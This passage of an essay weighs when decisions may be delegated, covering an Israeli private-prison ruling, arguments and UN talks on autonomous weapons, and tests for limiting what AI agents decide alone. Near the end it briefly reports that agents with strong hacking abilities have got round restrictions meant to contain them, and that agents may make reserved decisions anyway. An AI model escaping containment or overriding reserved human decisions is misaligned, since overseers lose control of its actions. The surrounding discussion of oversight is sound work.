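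### Employees, contracts and other countries

Prison officers employed by the state are also private individuals, with their own financial interests and opinions about prisoners. The American law professor Alexander Volokh, who reviews books by Cordelli and by Dorfman and Harel in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, is a leading critic of the idea that public employees and contractors are deeply different. Both groups agreed to do their work for pay. If deference is what matters, the state can require it by contract, for example by obliging the company to obey every lawful instruction from the minister, including new ones.

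This seems to me a strong reply. The Israeli law had already put the company partly under public rules, since its staff came under the criminal law for civil servants and prisoners could take it to court as they could the prison service. Dorfman and Harel can say that a civil service also has a shared sense of purpose that no contract can supply. Some civil services do, but a prison service whose officers ignore the minister's policy has little of it, and a well-run company might have more. Whether people are publicly or privately employed is then a rough guide to whether they will defer, rather than a condition of their doing so.

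Private prisons are lawful in other countries, including the United States and Britain. When the Israeli judges ruled, they knew of no court that had held them unconstitutional, and Beinisch cited an American appeal judge who thought prisoners would be foolish to argue that they were. She replied that countries differ in their history and in what they expect of the state. That is a reasonable defence of a ruling on Israeli law, and it fits her claim about what private imprisonment expresses, since the same institution can mean different things in different places. It would not help Dorfman and Harel, whose argument should hold in any country.

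In *Debating privatization*, the philosopher Joseph Heath objects to sweeping arguments of this kind. He thinks that some privatisations worked and others failed, and that a reasonable person will judge them separately. He mentions that Theresa May's government in Britain quietly reversed an earlier prison privatisation. This shows that a state can hand over a prison without losing the power to take it back, which supports Levy's view of supervision. But it does not resolve the complaint of someone held there while the prison was privately run.

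### A machine that follows instructions perfectly

The ruling does not fit neatly into the distinction between rules against delegating a decision to anyone and rules against delegating it only to machines. Beinisch would allow the state to replace one prison officer with another, but not with a company's guard. The arguments behind her ruling differ in what they imply for software.

Suppose the Israeli prison service owns a system that decides when to isolate prisoners. It follows the minister's rules without error and gains nothing from keeping anyone locked up. Beinisch's objection to profit does not apply to it, although it might apply to a supplier that charged for each decision. The objection that the jailer is not the state is also weak, because the state owns and runs the system. Her argument about symbolic disrespect could still apply if Israelis saw isolation by computer as a sign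 that nobody cared what happened to prisoners, but that argument would depend on public attitudes, which could change.

Dorfman and Harel's argument is less favourable to the machine, because they deny that conformity is enough, and even perfect obedience is only conformity. *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024) draws this conclusion about AI in general, including systems that governments use for punishment, parole and welfare payments. It argues that an algorithm's decisions are not made in the name of citizens and so cannot count as public decisions. This objection does not depend on the algorithm making errors. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) similarly describes an article whose objections are expected to remain after any technical fix for bias and opacity.

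However, a machine need not take part in a practice if officials are acting through it. An electronic lock does not defer to anybody, yet nobody thinks it stops the state from being the one that punishes the prisoner. The same is true of a program that releases each prisoner on the date the court has set. The objection becomes serious when the rules require judgement. If they allow isolation "where necessary to keep order", and the system isolates a prisoner for thirty hours after an argument in the canteen, the system, rather than an official, has judged that this was necessary.

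Even then, it is unclear what the machine lacks. If acting in the state's name means setting one's own views aside and responding to each new instruction, the machine does this better than any guard. If it means helping to work out what the state's judgement should be, a guard can do so by telling the governor that the isolation rule is making fights worse, or by refusing an order he thinks unlawful. But future systems might report such problems too, and some guards never do. Dorfman and Harel could insist that only members of the political community can take part in the practice, but they would then need to explain why membership matters so much to a prisoner who receives the same treatment either way.

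Cordelli's argument seems the most useful for deciding how much the system should be allowed to decide. The system has no private will to impose on Yoav, but someone still has to settle what "necessary" means, just as someone had to choose the weights in the phone subsidy example. Unless the minister has decided how to weigh a raised voice against a clean record, Yoav is in isolation under a standard that no one with authority has chosen. If a governor reviewed his case within the hour and decided for herself to keep him there, her decision would authorize the rest of his thirty hours in isolation, but not the first hour.

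## Autonomous weapons: a bar on machines alone

Every government with an army lets soldiers kill on its behalf, even one that hesitates to let a company lock people up. Ministers delegate this power to generals, and it eventually reaches a nineteen-year-old conscript at a checkpoint, who may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching driver is an attacker. Nobody thinks the minister must make that decision herself. Anyone who would let the conscript decide but not a machine therefore has to identify something the conscript has and the machine lacks, or show that the machine would make more mistakes.

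Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. A commander who sends one into a valley to destroy any tank it finds has decided to attack, but she has not chosen which tanks, and she may not know whether there are any. The dispute is about whether a machine may choose the targets when people will die as a result.

### The dignity argument

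Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, called for a moratorium on these weapons in 2013, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In that report and in later articles, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Even in war, people must treat an enemy as a person whose life has value, not as an object.
2. This requires someone to consider whether his death is necessary, and to be able to hold back.
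3. A machine cannot consider this. It only matches data about him to a description of a target.
4. So a machine that selects and kills him violates his dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed him.

Heyns added that someone facing a machine cannot appeal to its humanity, whereas a soldier might at least take pity on him.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, used law to reach a similar conclusion in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012). International law prohibits arbitrary killing. Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has judged it to be justified, just as a conviction requires a court to consider the case. Both men argue that the person targeted is owed a human decision, which resembles the claim that a defendant is owed a judge who bears the moral weight of the sentence.

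### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine cannot replicate it. This is mainly a reason to expect bad decisions. The second argument assumes that the machine decides as well as the best soldier:

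1. It is morally better to kill for the right reasons than to do so for bad reasons or for none.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So when a machine kills, something is morally missing, even if it kills exactly the people a good soldier would have killed.

They support the first premise with the example of a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group. Although his country is fighting a just war against them and he kills only people he may lawfully kill, most of us would still rather send someone else.

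But unlike the racist, who has bad reasons, the machine has no reasons at all. It is more like a soldier who feels nothing about the enemy and follows his orders exactly. Many people would find him chilling, though some commanders might prefer him to one who hates the enemy.

The argument also doesn't fully explain why the machine's reasons matter. Michael Robillard argued in "No Such Thing as Killer Robots" (2018) that the people who design and deploy the weapon make the real decisions. If he is right, the machine lacks reasons only as a rifle does, and the commander may have excellent ones. Purves and his colleagues can reply that the commander's reasons concern the attack as a whole, since she knows nothing about the particular people it will kill. They claim only to have found a moral objection that other considerations can outweigh.

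### Sparrow on respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought the case for autonomous weapons was stronger than many critics admitted, but he still defended an objection to them in "Robots and Respect" (2016). He drew on Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972), which argued that hostility towards a person must be directed at him as a person, in a way that one could try to justify to him. Sparrow's argument can be set out like this:

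1. Respect for enemies requires a minimal relationship between the people who attack and the people they attack.
2. That relationship exists only if someone decides that these people should be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its targets, nobody has decided this about them.
4. So the attack fails to respect them.

Sparrow accepted that ideas of respect depend partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier does him no physical harm, but nearly everyone sees it as an insult. Sparrow's objection would weaken if people came to see autonomous weapons as ordinary. The Israeli court's claim about what private prisons express would weaken in the same way if Israelis came to see those prisons differently.

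### Missiles and frightened conscripts

Jenkins and Purves replied to Sparrow that armies already use weapons in ways that involve no more respect than autonomous weapons do. A missile crew may fire at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away and know nothing about the people there. A frightened conscript may shoot before considering anything.

Sparrow's supporters can reply that the missile crew's commander at least chose that building, and that the conscript had a duty to think before he fired. Both points are true, but they do little to show that the people killed were treated with respect. The conscript did wrong by ignoring his duty, but having that duty doesn't mean he respected his victim. And if the commander knew only that enemy soldiers were using the building, there is little difference between the missile and the autonomous weapon.

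Landmines are a harder comparison for anyone who thinks autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years later, without anyone having chosen that person as a target. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument should say that mines are disrespectful too. That is consistent, but states that gave up mines did so mainly because mines kill and maim civilians.

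The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in a 2016 essay that critics who see autonomous weapons as a threat to human dignity are stretching the concept. He would reserve it for grave wrongs such as humiliation. Autonomous weapons might be used to commit such wrongs, for instance if a state kept a village in constant terror of attack, but a state could do the same with piloted aircraft. He thought it makes little difference to the victims whether anyone is at the controls.

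The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further and argued that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010), he wrote that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, and that it does not get angry when a friend dies. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin's claim was about machines that engineers might build, while the survey is evidence only about human troops.

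If he is right, the dignity argument faces a serious problem. Suppose an army can take a town of 10,000 civilians with either soldiers, who would wrongly kill about 40 civilians, or autonomous weapons, which would wrongly kill about 25. Using the weapons would lower each resident's risk of being wrongly killed from 0.4% to 0.25%. If the claim to a human decision belongs to the residents, most of them would surely give it up. Jenkins and Purves similarly argued that choosing the weapon that kills fewer civilians can itself be a way of respecting them.

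However, fewer deaths in each battle need not mean fewer deaths overall. Heyns worried that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. If the army in this example attacked two such towns instead of one, it would wrongly kill about 50 people. This risk is a good reason for caution, but it is separate from the argument about dignity.

### Meaningful human control

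Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It soon became popular, perhaps partly because people who disagreed about what it required could all support it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and set two conditions for such control.

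Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons make relevant. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to stop tanks from entering a town but wants it to spare anyone who surrenders. One tank's crew climbs out and waves a white cloth. If the weapon fires because the tank still matches its target description, it has not tracked her reasons, even though it worked as designed.

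The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises that she is morally responsible for its effects. A commander who has watched the system fail in fog and uses it only in clear weather might meet this condition, but one who has only read the manufacturer's brochure probably doesn't.

Having a person approve each attack is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. An operator who has ten seconds to accept or reject a target on a screen may understand too little to be responsible in the relevant sense. The evidence on nominal review in courts and job centres is a reason to worry about this.

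The account falls short of what Heyns wanted, because a weapon could satisfy both conditions and still kill a man whom nobody had considered individually. The account also leaves open whose reasons the weapon should track when a minister, a commander and an engineer disagree.

### What states have agreed

As of December 2026, no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to their use. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

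Support for a treaty has grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, counted 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, put the number above 70 by March 2026. According to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 states backed binding rules by November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

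The parties' group of experts had worked on a common text since 2024. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), treats "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to ensure that states use these weapons lawfully. Suggested measures include limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to switch the weapon off. The draft also provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", much as Albania's Constitutional Court held about public powers.

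The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) reports that the United States had sought flexibility over human judgement.

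Earlier on the day the group adopted the report, the chair put on record how its members understood their definition of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation chosen by military personnel and a category of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses from a category still meets the definition. This distinction closely follows the one between execution and decision, since an order to destroy "that column" leaves much less to decide than an order to destroy "tanks".

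The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations, but the conference did not agree.

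The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind states. It passed the first in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour, and another a year later with 166. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a call for negotiations.

The United States and China have made a narrower commitment. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it set up no way to check whether either country complied.

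### An intrinsic objection or fear of error?

Most of the draft text is based on fear of error and misuse. It requires human judgement as a means of complying with the law, so the stated reason for the requirement would no longer apply if a machine complied just as reliably without human judgement. The draft mentions "ethical considerations" once, and repeats an older rule that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where treaties don't. Heyns's supporters could appeal to either passage, but neither prohibits a machine from choosing whom to kill.

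The draft could also be read as support for a stronger, constitutive argument. It asks states to ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations involved in an attack, and it says that the laws of war bind people and states rather than machines. Someone might conclude that a commander's duty to weigh civilian deaths against military gain is a duty to judge for herself, which she cannot fulfil by getting the right answer from a machine. But Turkey put on record that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard, and Russia would leave the form of control to each state. Arguments about compliance are probably more likely to win consensus, because states that disagree about dignity can still agree that weapons should not hit people who are not lawful targets.

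The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, uses both intrinsic and risk-based arguments. In a statement quoted by AP, it said that people must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, which sounds like an intrinsic objection. But its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people mostly because of the risks. The weapons might attack civilians, or attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police might also use them, and armed groups might acquire them.

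The ICRC also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This proposal, too, has more to do with risk than dignity. The ICRC contrasts these targets with a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, which may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. But if the objection is that no machine should choose who dies, it applies to a tank's crew as much as to a soldier on foot. Heyns could reply that the machine chose the tank rather than the crew, though the commander who sent the machine knew the crew would probably be inside.

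The statement by Biden and Xi gives no reason. Fear of error would be enough to justify it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and a machine might have passed it on as genuine. The statement also doesn't require a president to decide personally. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and the statement would not rule that out, because the commanders were human.

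Two careful people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a leader should retaliate against a city whose people had no part in the attack. Better sensors could make false alarms very rare, but they would not resolve that disagreement.

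## Tests for where delegation to an AI agent should stop

The negotiators in Geneva have spent more than a decade on one kind of decision, but anyone who builds an AI agent needs a test that covers thousands, from picking a flight to refusing a prisoner parole. Researchers have proposed several tests, which often give different results for the same task.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. This reason would no longer apply if someone found out how. Several later writers have looked for a limit that would hold even then.

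### Decisions that need a person present

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that some government decisions form a "non-delegable core", an idea that Engin and David Hand had set out in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). A decision belongs to the core if it involves any of the following:

- fundamental rights
- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
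- moral judgement that depends on context, so that nobody can fully specify it in advance

For these decisions, a person must be present in the act of deciding. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government decision is legitimate only if someone answers for it, and only if the authority behind it traces back to the people the government represents.
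2. An AI system cannot bear responsibility, so if it makes the decision, the chain of authority ends with nobody.
3. For decisions in the core, only a human decision-maker can fill this gap.
4. So governments may not delegate these decisions to AI, however well it would make them.

The third step needs more support. Engin and colleagues write that ministers used to bear personal responsibility for every decision made under their authority, although civil servants must have made most of those decisions without them. If a minister could answer for a civil servant's decision to deport someone, it isn't obvious why she couldn't answer for a program's. One reply is that the civil servant was answerable too, because the minister could question and dismiss him. But this shows only that fewer people can answer for a program's decision, not that nobody can.

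Engin and colleagues respond to three objections. One is that people write the rules the system follows, so its decisions are really human ones. They reply that decisions in the core are exactly those that no rule can settle beforehand. Another is that a second AI system could check the first. They answer that the chain would be longer but still wouldn't end with a person. The objection they consider strongest is that a good algorithm may be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that it improves what the system does without settling who is answerable for the system's decisions.

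They also claim that better systems make the problem worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it, and the more pressure she is under to defer. They call this the accountability-capability paradox and cite Robodebt as an illustration. In Robodebt, a government did remove human checks, but the system was crude and often wrong. The case suggests that officials may defer to software to save time and money, whether or not it works well.

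Some harms appear only when many decisions are added together. A social media company's decision about whether to remove one post may not threaten anyone's rights, but millions of such decisions can narrow what a country's citizens hear. For such cases, Engin and colleagues want an institution that continuously monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, but they do not require a person to make each decision.

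### Describing and judging

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) classifies decisions by what the machine reports rather than by how much is at stake. An image classifier might label a photograph "man", "black bag" or "inside", which are descriptions. It might also label the man "suspicious", which combines description with negative judgment, or simply "bad". Robbins thinks opaque machines should only describe. A camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person should decide whether he is suspicious.

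His later article, *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), gives four reasons:

- Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. People can check whether there was a black bag, but there is no similar check for "suspicious".
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires.
- Machines that evaluate could change people's values.
- We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot supply them.

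Hiring illustrates the worry about values. If a company's software learns from past hiring to label some applications "strong", its managers may gradually come to use "strong" to mean whatever the software picks out. The point about measurement is less convincing, because schools check examiners by comparing their marks with those of other examiners, and they could check software the same way. The last reason may also weaken, because language models already give reasons for their answers. As noted in the discussion of Caputo's proposals, though, those may not be the reasons that produced the answers.

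The line between describing and judging is also hard to draw. "Loitering" suggests that the man has no good reason to be there, but a system could not know whether he was waiting for a friend. A machine can avoid the word "dangerous" by reporting a 70% chance that police will arrest him again within two years. This is a description that researchers can check against what happens, but a judge may treat it the same way as the word "dangerous". Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave take a position similar to Robbins's in *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, their evidence to a British review of standards in public life.

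Torrecilla Pinero argues that moral judgement is personal by its nature, so nobody can delegate it. He starts from five claims: persons differ fundamentally from things, practical wisdom does not reduce to rules, each person is an end in himself, responsibility is part of being a person, and persons can begin something new (an idea that recalls Arendt). He concludes that algorithms may help people deliberate, but that delegating the judgement to them removes the person who judges. His examples are risk scores in criminal justice and AI that steers decisions about health insurance coverage. *Normative Principles for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that AI systems lack consciousness and genuine intentions.

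This constitutive argument is persuasive about a person's own moral views, for much the same reason as Hills's point about the nurse who defers to an assistant. But it would count equally against adopting a priest's opinion, so it supports a bar on deferring to anyone about morality, not just to machines. It also doesn't show that every decision affecting people must come from a moral judgement. An insurer could follow a published list of covered treatments, and a patient might prefer the list to an employee's moral judgement.

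### Tests that start from the user

Mateescu's five conditions concern the relationship between a user and her agent, and don't rule out delegating any particular decision. The user must authorise the agent, and accepting a company's general terms does not count as authorisation. The agent's scope must be limited, and the user must be able to oversee it in a way she understands, contest what it does, and keep her own practical skills.

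Mateescu adds a way to check each condition. For example, an auditor would look for activity logs and ways to reverse an action, and would treat it as a failure if the agent's authority came from a default setting.

Stefano Valente proposes a stricter test in Futurium's *The Interposition Problem*. Futurium is a discussion platform run by the European Commission, and the post is a contributor's proposal rather than Commission policy. Valente would assess each action by four properties:

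- whether anyone can undo it
- how much it affects the user's interests
- how far it expresses who the user is
- whether there is time for a person to review it properly

These properties determine when an agent must ask first. An agent may never carry out by itself an action that is both fully irreversible and closely tied to the user's identity, even if the user consents. Valente's examples are starting or ending important relationships, making irrevocable payments above a limit the user sets, making high-stakes public statements in the user's name, making medical decisions with irreversible effects, and submitting legal filings or binding contracts. In a reply to a reader, he adds creating another agent without specific permission.

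The examples do not fit the definition well. Buying a non-refundable train ticket creates a binding contract, but it reveals little about who the traveller is. The spending limit is also odd in a rule meant to apply regardless of consent, because the user can escape the rule by setting the limit very high.

### Seven tasks

The table applies the five tests to seven tasks. In each task, the agent has a general instruction but must choose and act without asking anyone. The people who proposed the tests did not work through these tasks, so the answers are inferences from what they wrote.

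| May the agent do this alone? | Engin and colleagues | Robbins | Torrecilla Pinero | Mateescu | Futurium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebook a flight | Outside the test | Only list the flights | Yes | Yes, within a budget | Yes, though it makes a contract |
| Send an apology | Outside the test | No | No | Yes, if the user authorised it and can follow it up | Probably not |
| Vote the user's shares | Outside the test | Only as instructed | Not on moral questions | Yes, within set limits | Yes, on routine questions |
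| Fill in an election ballot | Unclear | Only as instructed | Only as instructed | No, because nobody can undo it | No |
| Accept treatment for its unconscious user | No, if this is a government decision | Only predict her wishes | No | No, because she cannot supervise it | No, if the effects are irreversible |
| Score public tenders | Yes, if fixed criteria settle the score | Only on factual criteria | Not on moral criteria | Yes, if officials can check and correct it | Yes, but not sign the contract |
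| Refuse parole | No | No | No | Yes, if the parole board can check and reverse it | Unclear |

The parole row shows one reason for the disagreement. Engin and colleagues want to protect people subject to government power, so they reject an automated refusal of parole. Mateescu's conditions protect the user, here the parole board. The board could authorise, limit, understand and correct the agent, but the prisoner could do none of these. Valente's test has the same gap, since it concerns the user's interests and identity. Anyone applying either test to a public body would have to extend it to the people affected.

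Apologies produce the opposite result. They are outside the non-delegable core because no government is involved, but a friend who receives one may care very much who decided to send it. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what it is for, and identifies five common purposes that lead to different institutions. The table supports this criticism, because a test designed to keep ministers answerable doesn't help a man decide whether to let his agent apologise to his sister.

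Sometimes a test gives a sensible answer for a poor reason. Mateescu's conditions rule out delegating a vote mainly because the voter cannot correct it once it is cast. But online voters in Estonia can change their votes until voting closes. An Estonian could check her agent's choice and reverse it, so the conditions might let the agent choose for her, even though the usual reasons for keeping votes personal apply equally in Estonia.

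The tests come closest to agreeing about medical treatment, but Robbins's test permits an agent to predict what its user would have said, because the prediction describes her and makes no evaluation. If the hospital always follows that prediction, the agent has in effect accepted the treatment for her.

Many of the answers also depend on vague terms. A fixed fine for speeding is coercive, and deciding which school a child attends may affect her right to education. If both belong to the non-delegable core, governments would have to stop automating many decisions that hardly anyone minds having automated. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out where the boundary lies in each field. "Irreversible" is no clearer, since neither a day in prison nor an hour in a queue can be given back. Whether an action expresses who someone is varies from person to person, as one would expect from Raz's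 independence condition. An investor who cares only about returns may not mind who votes his shares, while a nun who bought shares in an arms company to vote against it would mind very much.

Public opinion shows where people hesitate to delegate, though it doesn't settle where delegation should stop. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom judged nine of 45 tasks. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical health, mental health or work. People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less automation, while concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. The result for communication doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that people dislike AI-written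 apologies, because communication is a broad category and the earlier studies mostly asked people to judge somebody else's message.

### Does approving a rule count as deciding the case?

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that most institutions delegate by approving rules instead of deciding everything case by case, and proposes that AI agents work the same way. The institution would define an "envelope" of permitted actions. The agent would act alone inside the envelope, ask at its boundary, and outside it refuse or refer the matter to someone else.

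An action is inside the envelope if it meets four kinds of condition, which concern roughly what the instruction means, what the evidence supports, what procedure requires and what the institution allows. Since an agent often cannot be sure that an action meets them all, the paper also gives a version based on probability. The agent may take action *a* if

Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

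where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and *α* is the required level of confidence, which never falls as seriousness rises. An agent might need to be 90% sure before it moves a meeting but 99% sure before it refuses parole.

Suppose a parole board decides to refuse parole to anyone who has assaulted someone in prison during the past year, and lets an agent apply this rule whenever it is at least 99% sure that the rule fits. If the agent's estimates are accurate and every refusal only just reaches the threshold, about ten in every thousand refusals will be of people the rule doesn't cover. The board may find this acceptable, but it should know that by setting the threshold at 99% it has agreed to accept up to this many errors.

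Now suppose that Leon hit another prisoner eight months ago. Applying the rule to these facts requires no judgment, so it is fair to call the refusal the board's decision, which the agent only carried out. When a case leaves nothing to judge, approving the rule in advance does count as deciding it. A minister who signs a regulation decides thousands of cases in the same way.

But suppose Leon hit the man to stop him from strangling a guard. The rule still requires the board to refuse parole, and nobody has asked whether it should. A rule can make the decision the board's own without giving Leon the individual consideration he may be owed. A clear rule can therefore satisfy the authority argument, which is only about who holds the power, but not the owed-decision argument, which is that Leon has a claim to be heard.

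The board could add "unless there is a good reason for an exception". The agent would then have to judge what counts as a good reason, so the board would no longer have decided the case by approving the rule. Engin and colleagues are right about rules of this kind. They cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out that a rule against vehicles in a park leaves someone to decide whether it covers a child's electric car. But only the last of their four criteria, moral judgement that nobody can specify in advance, identifies such rules. Decisions that involve rights, coercion or irreversible effects can follow from a rule that leaves nothing open, such as one that requires a prison to release each prisoner on the date set by the court. Engin and colleagues' answer to the objection about rules does not work for those decisions.

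Asking the agent to refer unusual cases to a person would help, but the agent has to recognise that a case is unusual, and it will not if the file records only "assault, March". The board would do better to let Leon ask for a hearing himself.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) is more sceptical about rules, and argues that a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an AI agent will decide in 2026. This is too strong as a general claim, because a spending limit of £300 still works for purchases that nobody foresaw. The claim is much more plausible for an instruction such as "act in my interests", which leaves the agent to work out what the user has not thought about.

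### How advice becomes a decision

All five tests let machines help people decide, so they depend on a difference between helping and deciding that can disappear in practice. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a system which sets the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve everything.

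Suppose Ruth's flight home is cancelled and her agent shows her three of the forty alternatives. She chooses one without knowing about the option that would have mattered most to her, a slower train that would have let her visit her father on the way. The agent left it out because it ranked the options by arrival time.

The way an agent presents its advice also matters. Sim and colleagues, who built the experimental treatment proxy in Singapore, cite research in which an agent's emotional framing and style particularly swayed non-experts. The same software, giving the same recommendation with a warm explanation, could therefore in effect make the decision for one user but not for another.

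Telling people to watch more carefully is unlikely to solve this. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* cites human factors research showing that people become complacent and miss errors when they monitor a highly reliable system. The paper proposes building stages into expert work that a person has to carry out, instead of relying on the person to catch mistakes. A parole board might interview Leon and write down what would count as readiness for release before it saw any score. Its members would then have their own views to compare with the score. This requires more than a signature and is easier to check than "presence in the act of deciding".

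### What developers reserve for the user

Developers have had to set their own limits on delegation. Mateescu's example is Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which can book restaurants, arrange travel and buy tickets in the background. The user starts each task, which partly meets Mateescu's conditions on authorisation and scope. He leaves open how the tool will affect people's skills in the long term.

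When OpenAI launched its Operator agent in January 2025, it said the agent would ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. Users had to enter passwords and payment details themselves, and the agent would decline banking transactions and decisions about job applications. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, also asked permission before purchases and refused bank transfers. Anthropic began testing a browser extension in August 2025 that asked before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites. Companies often revise such rules, but these show what they thought needed a person's approval.

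The rules are closest to Valente's test, because they mostly concern money, privacy and actions that are hard to undo. They give less weight to whether an action expresses who the user is, so an email apologising to a sister needs the same approval as one ordering printer ink.

They also mostly reserve only the final approval for the user, so the agent can still shape the choice. Ruth must approve the purchase of her new ticket, but the agent may already have decided which flights she sees. If the agent asked what mattered to her and then bought the ticket without asking again, she would make more of the decision herself but have less protection against a mistaken payment.

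Approval can easily become a formality. Valente warns that people who face constant requests start to approve everything, so asking more often can reduce their control. He also describes prompts that make refusing so awkward that the agent effectively decides and the user takes the blame. He suggests measuring how long users take to approve and whether they treat serious requests differently from trivial ones. If someone approves a £4 coffee and a £4,000 holiday equally fast, the prompt probably has no effect on their decisions.

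Users' own preferences are less clear. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who were open to some automation how they would like an AI system to do the task. About 66% of the answers included a request for help or collaboration, and 48% included a request for the system to do the work itself, with some including both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the system did. But the researchers did not ask about limits, and many people may have assumed that they would have the final say.

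Developers set different rules for organisations that build services on their models, and these rules are nearer to the non-delegable core. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields that included medicine, law and essential government services. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 went further on one of the seven tasks, banning the use of its models to determine parole eligibility. Requiring human review is less strict than what Engin and colleagues call for, since they think review after the fact is not enough.

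Developers have been less specific about decisions inside their own companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI agents take on more of its research, but has not said which ones. The paper recommends that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for staff, how they ensure those staff form their own judgement, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The last disclosure matters because, as the paper notes, agents with strong hacking abilities have already got round restrictions meant to contain them.

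Even when limits exist, they can be hard to find. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) write in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that developers currently bury them in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime settings. They propose a written delegation policy that grants authority in tiers. Such a policy would at least let a customer see, for example, that an agent may draft a contract but not sign it. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop, and discuss three kinds of oversight: after-the-fact auditing, real-time monitoring and steering.

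### People whom the machine would serve better

Any limit on delegation leaves someone worse off. Suppose Carla looks after her two disabled parents and receives a letter stopping her carer's benefit. She has a month to appeal, and she has told her agent to challenge any decision of this kind. As the deadline approaches, she is in hospital. The agent could file a short appeal, which she could withdraw later. Valente's proposal forbids this even with her consent, because a legal filing is in the core. She loses the benefit, and with it some of the control over her life that the rule was meant to protect.

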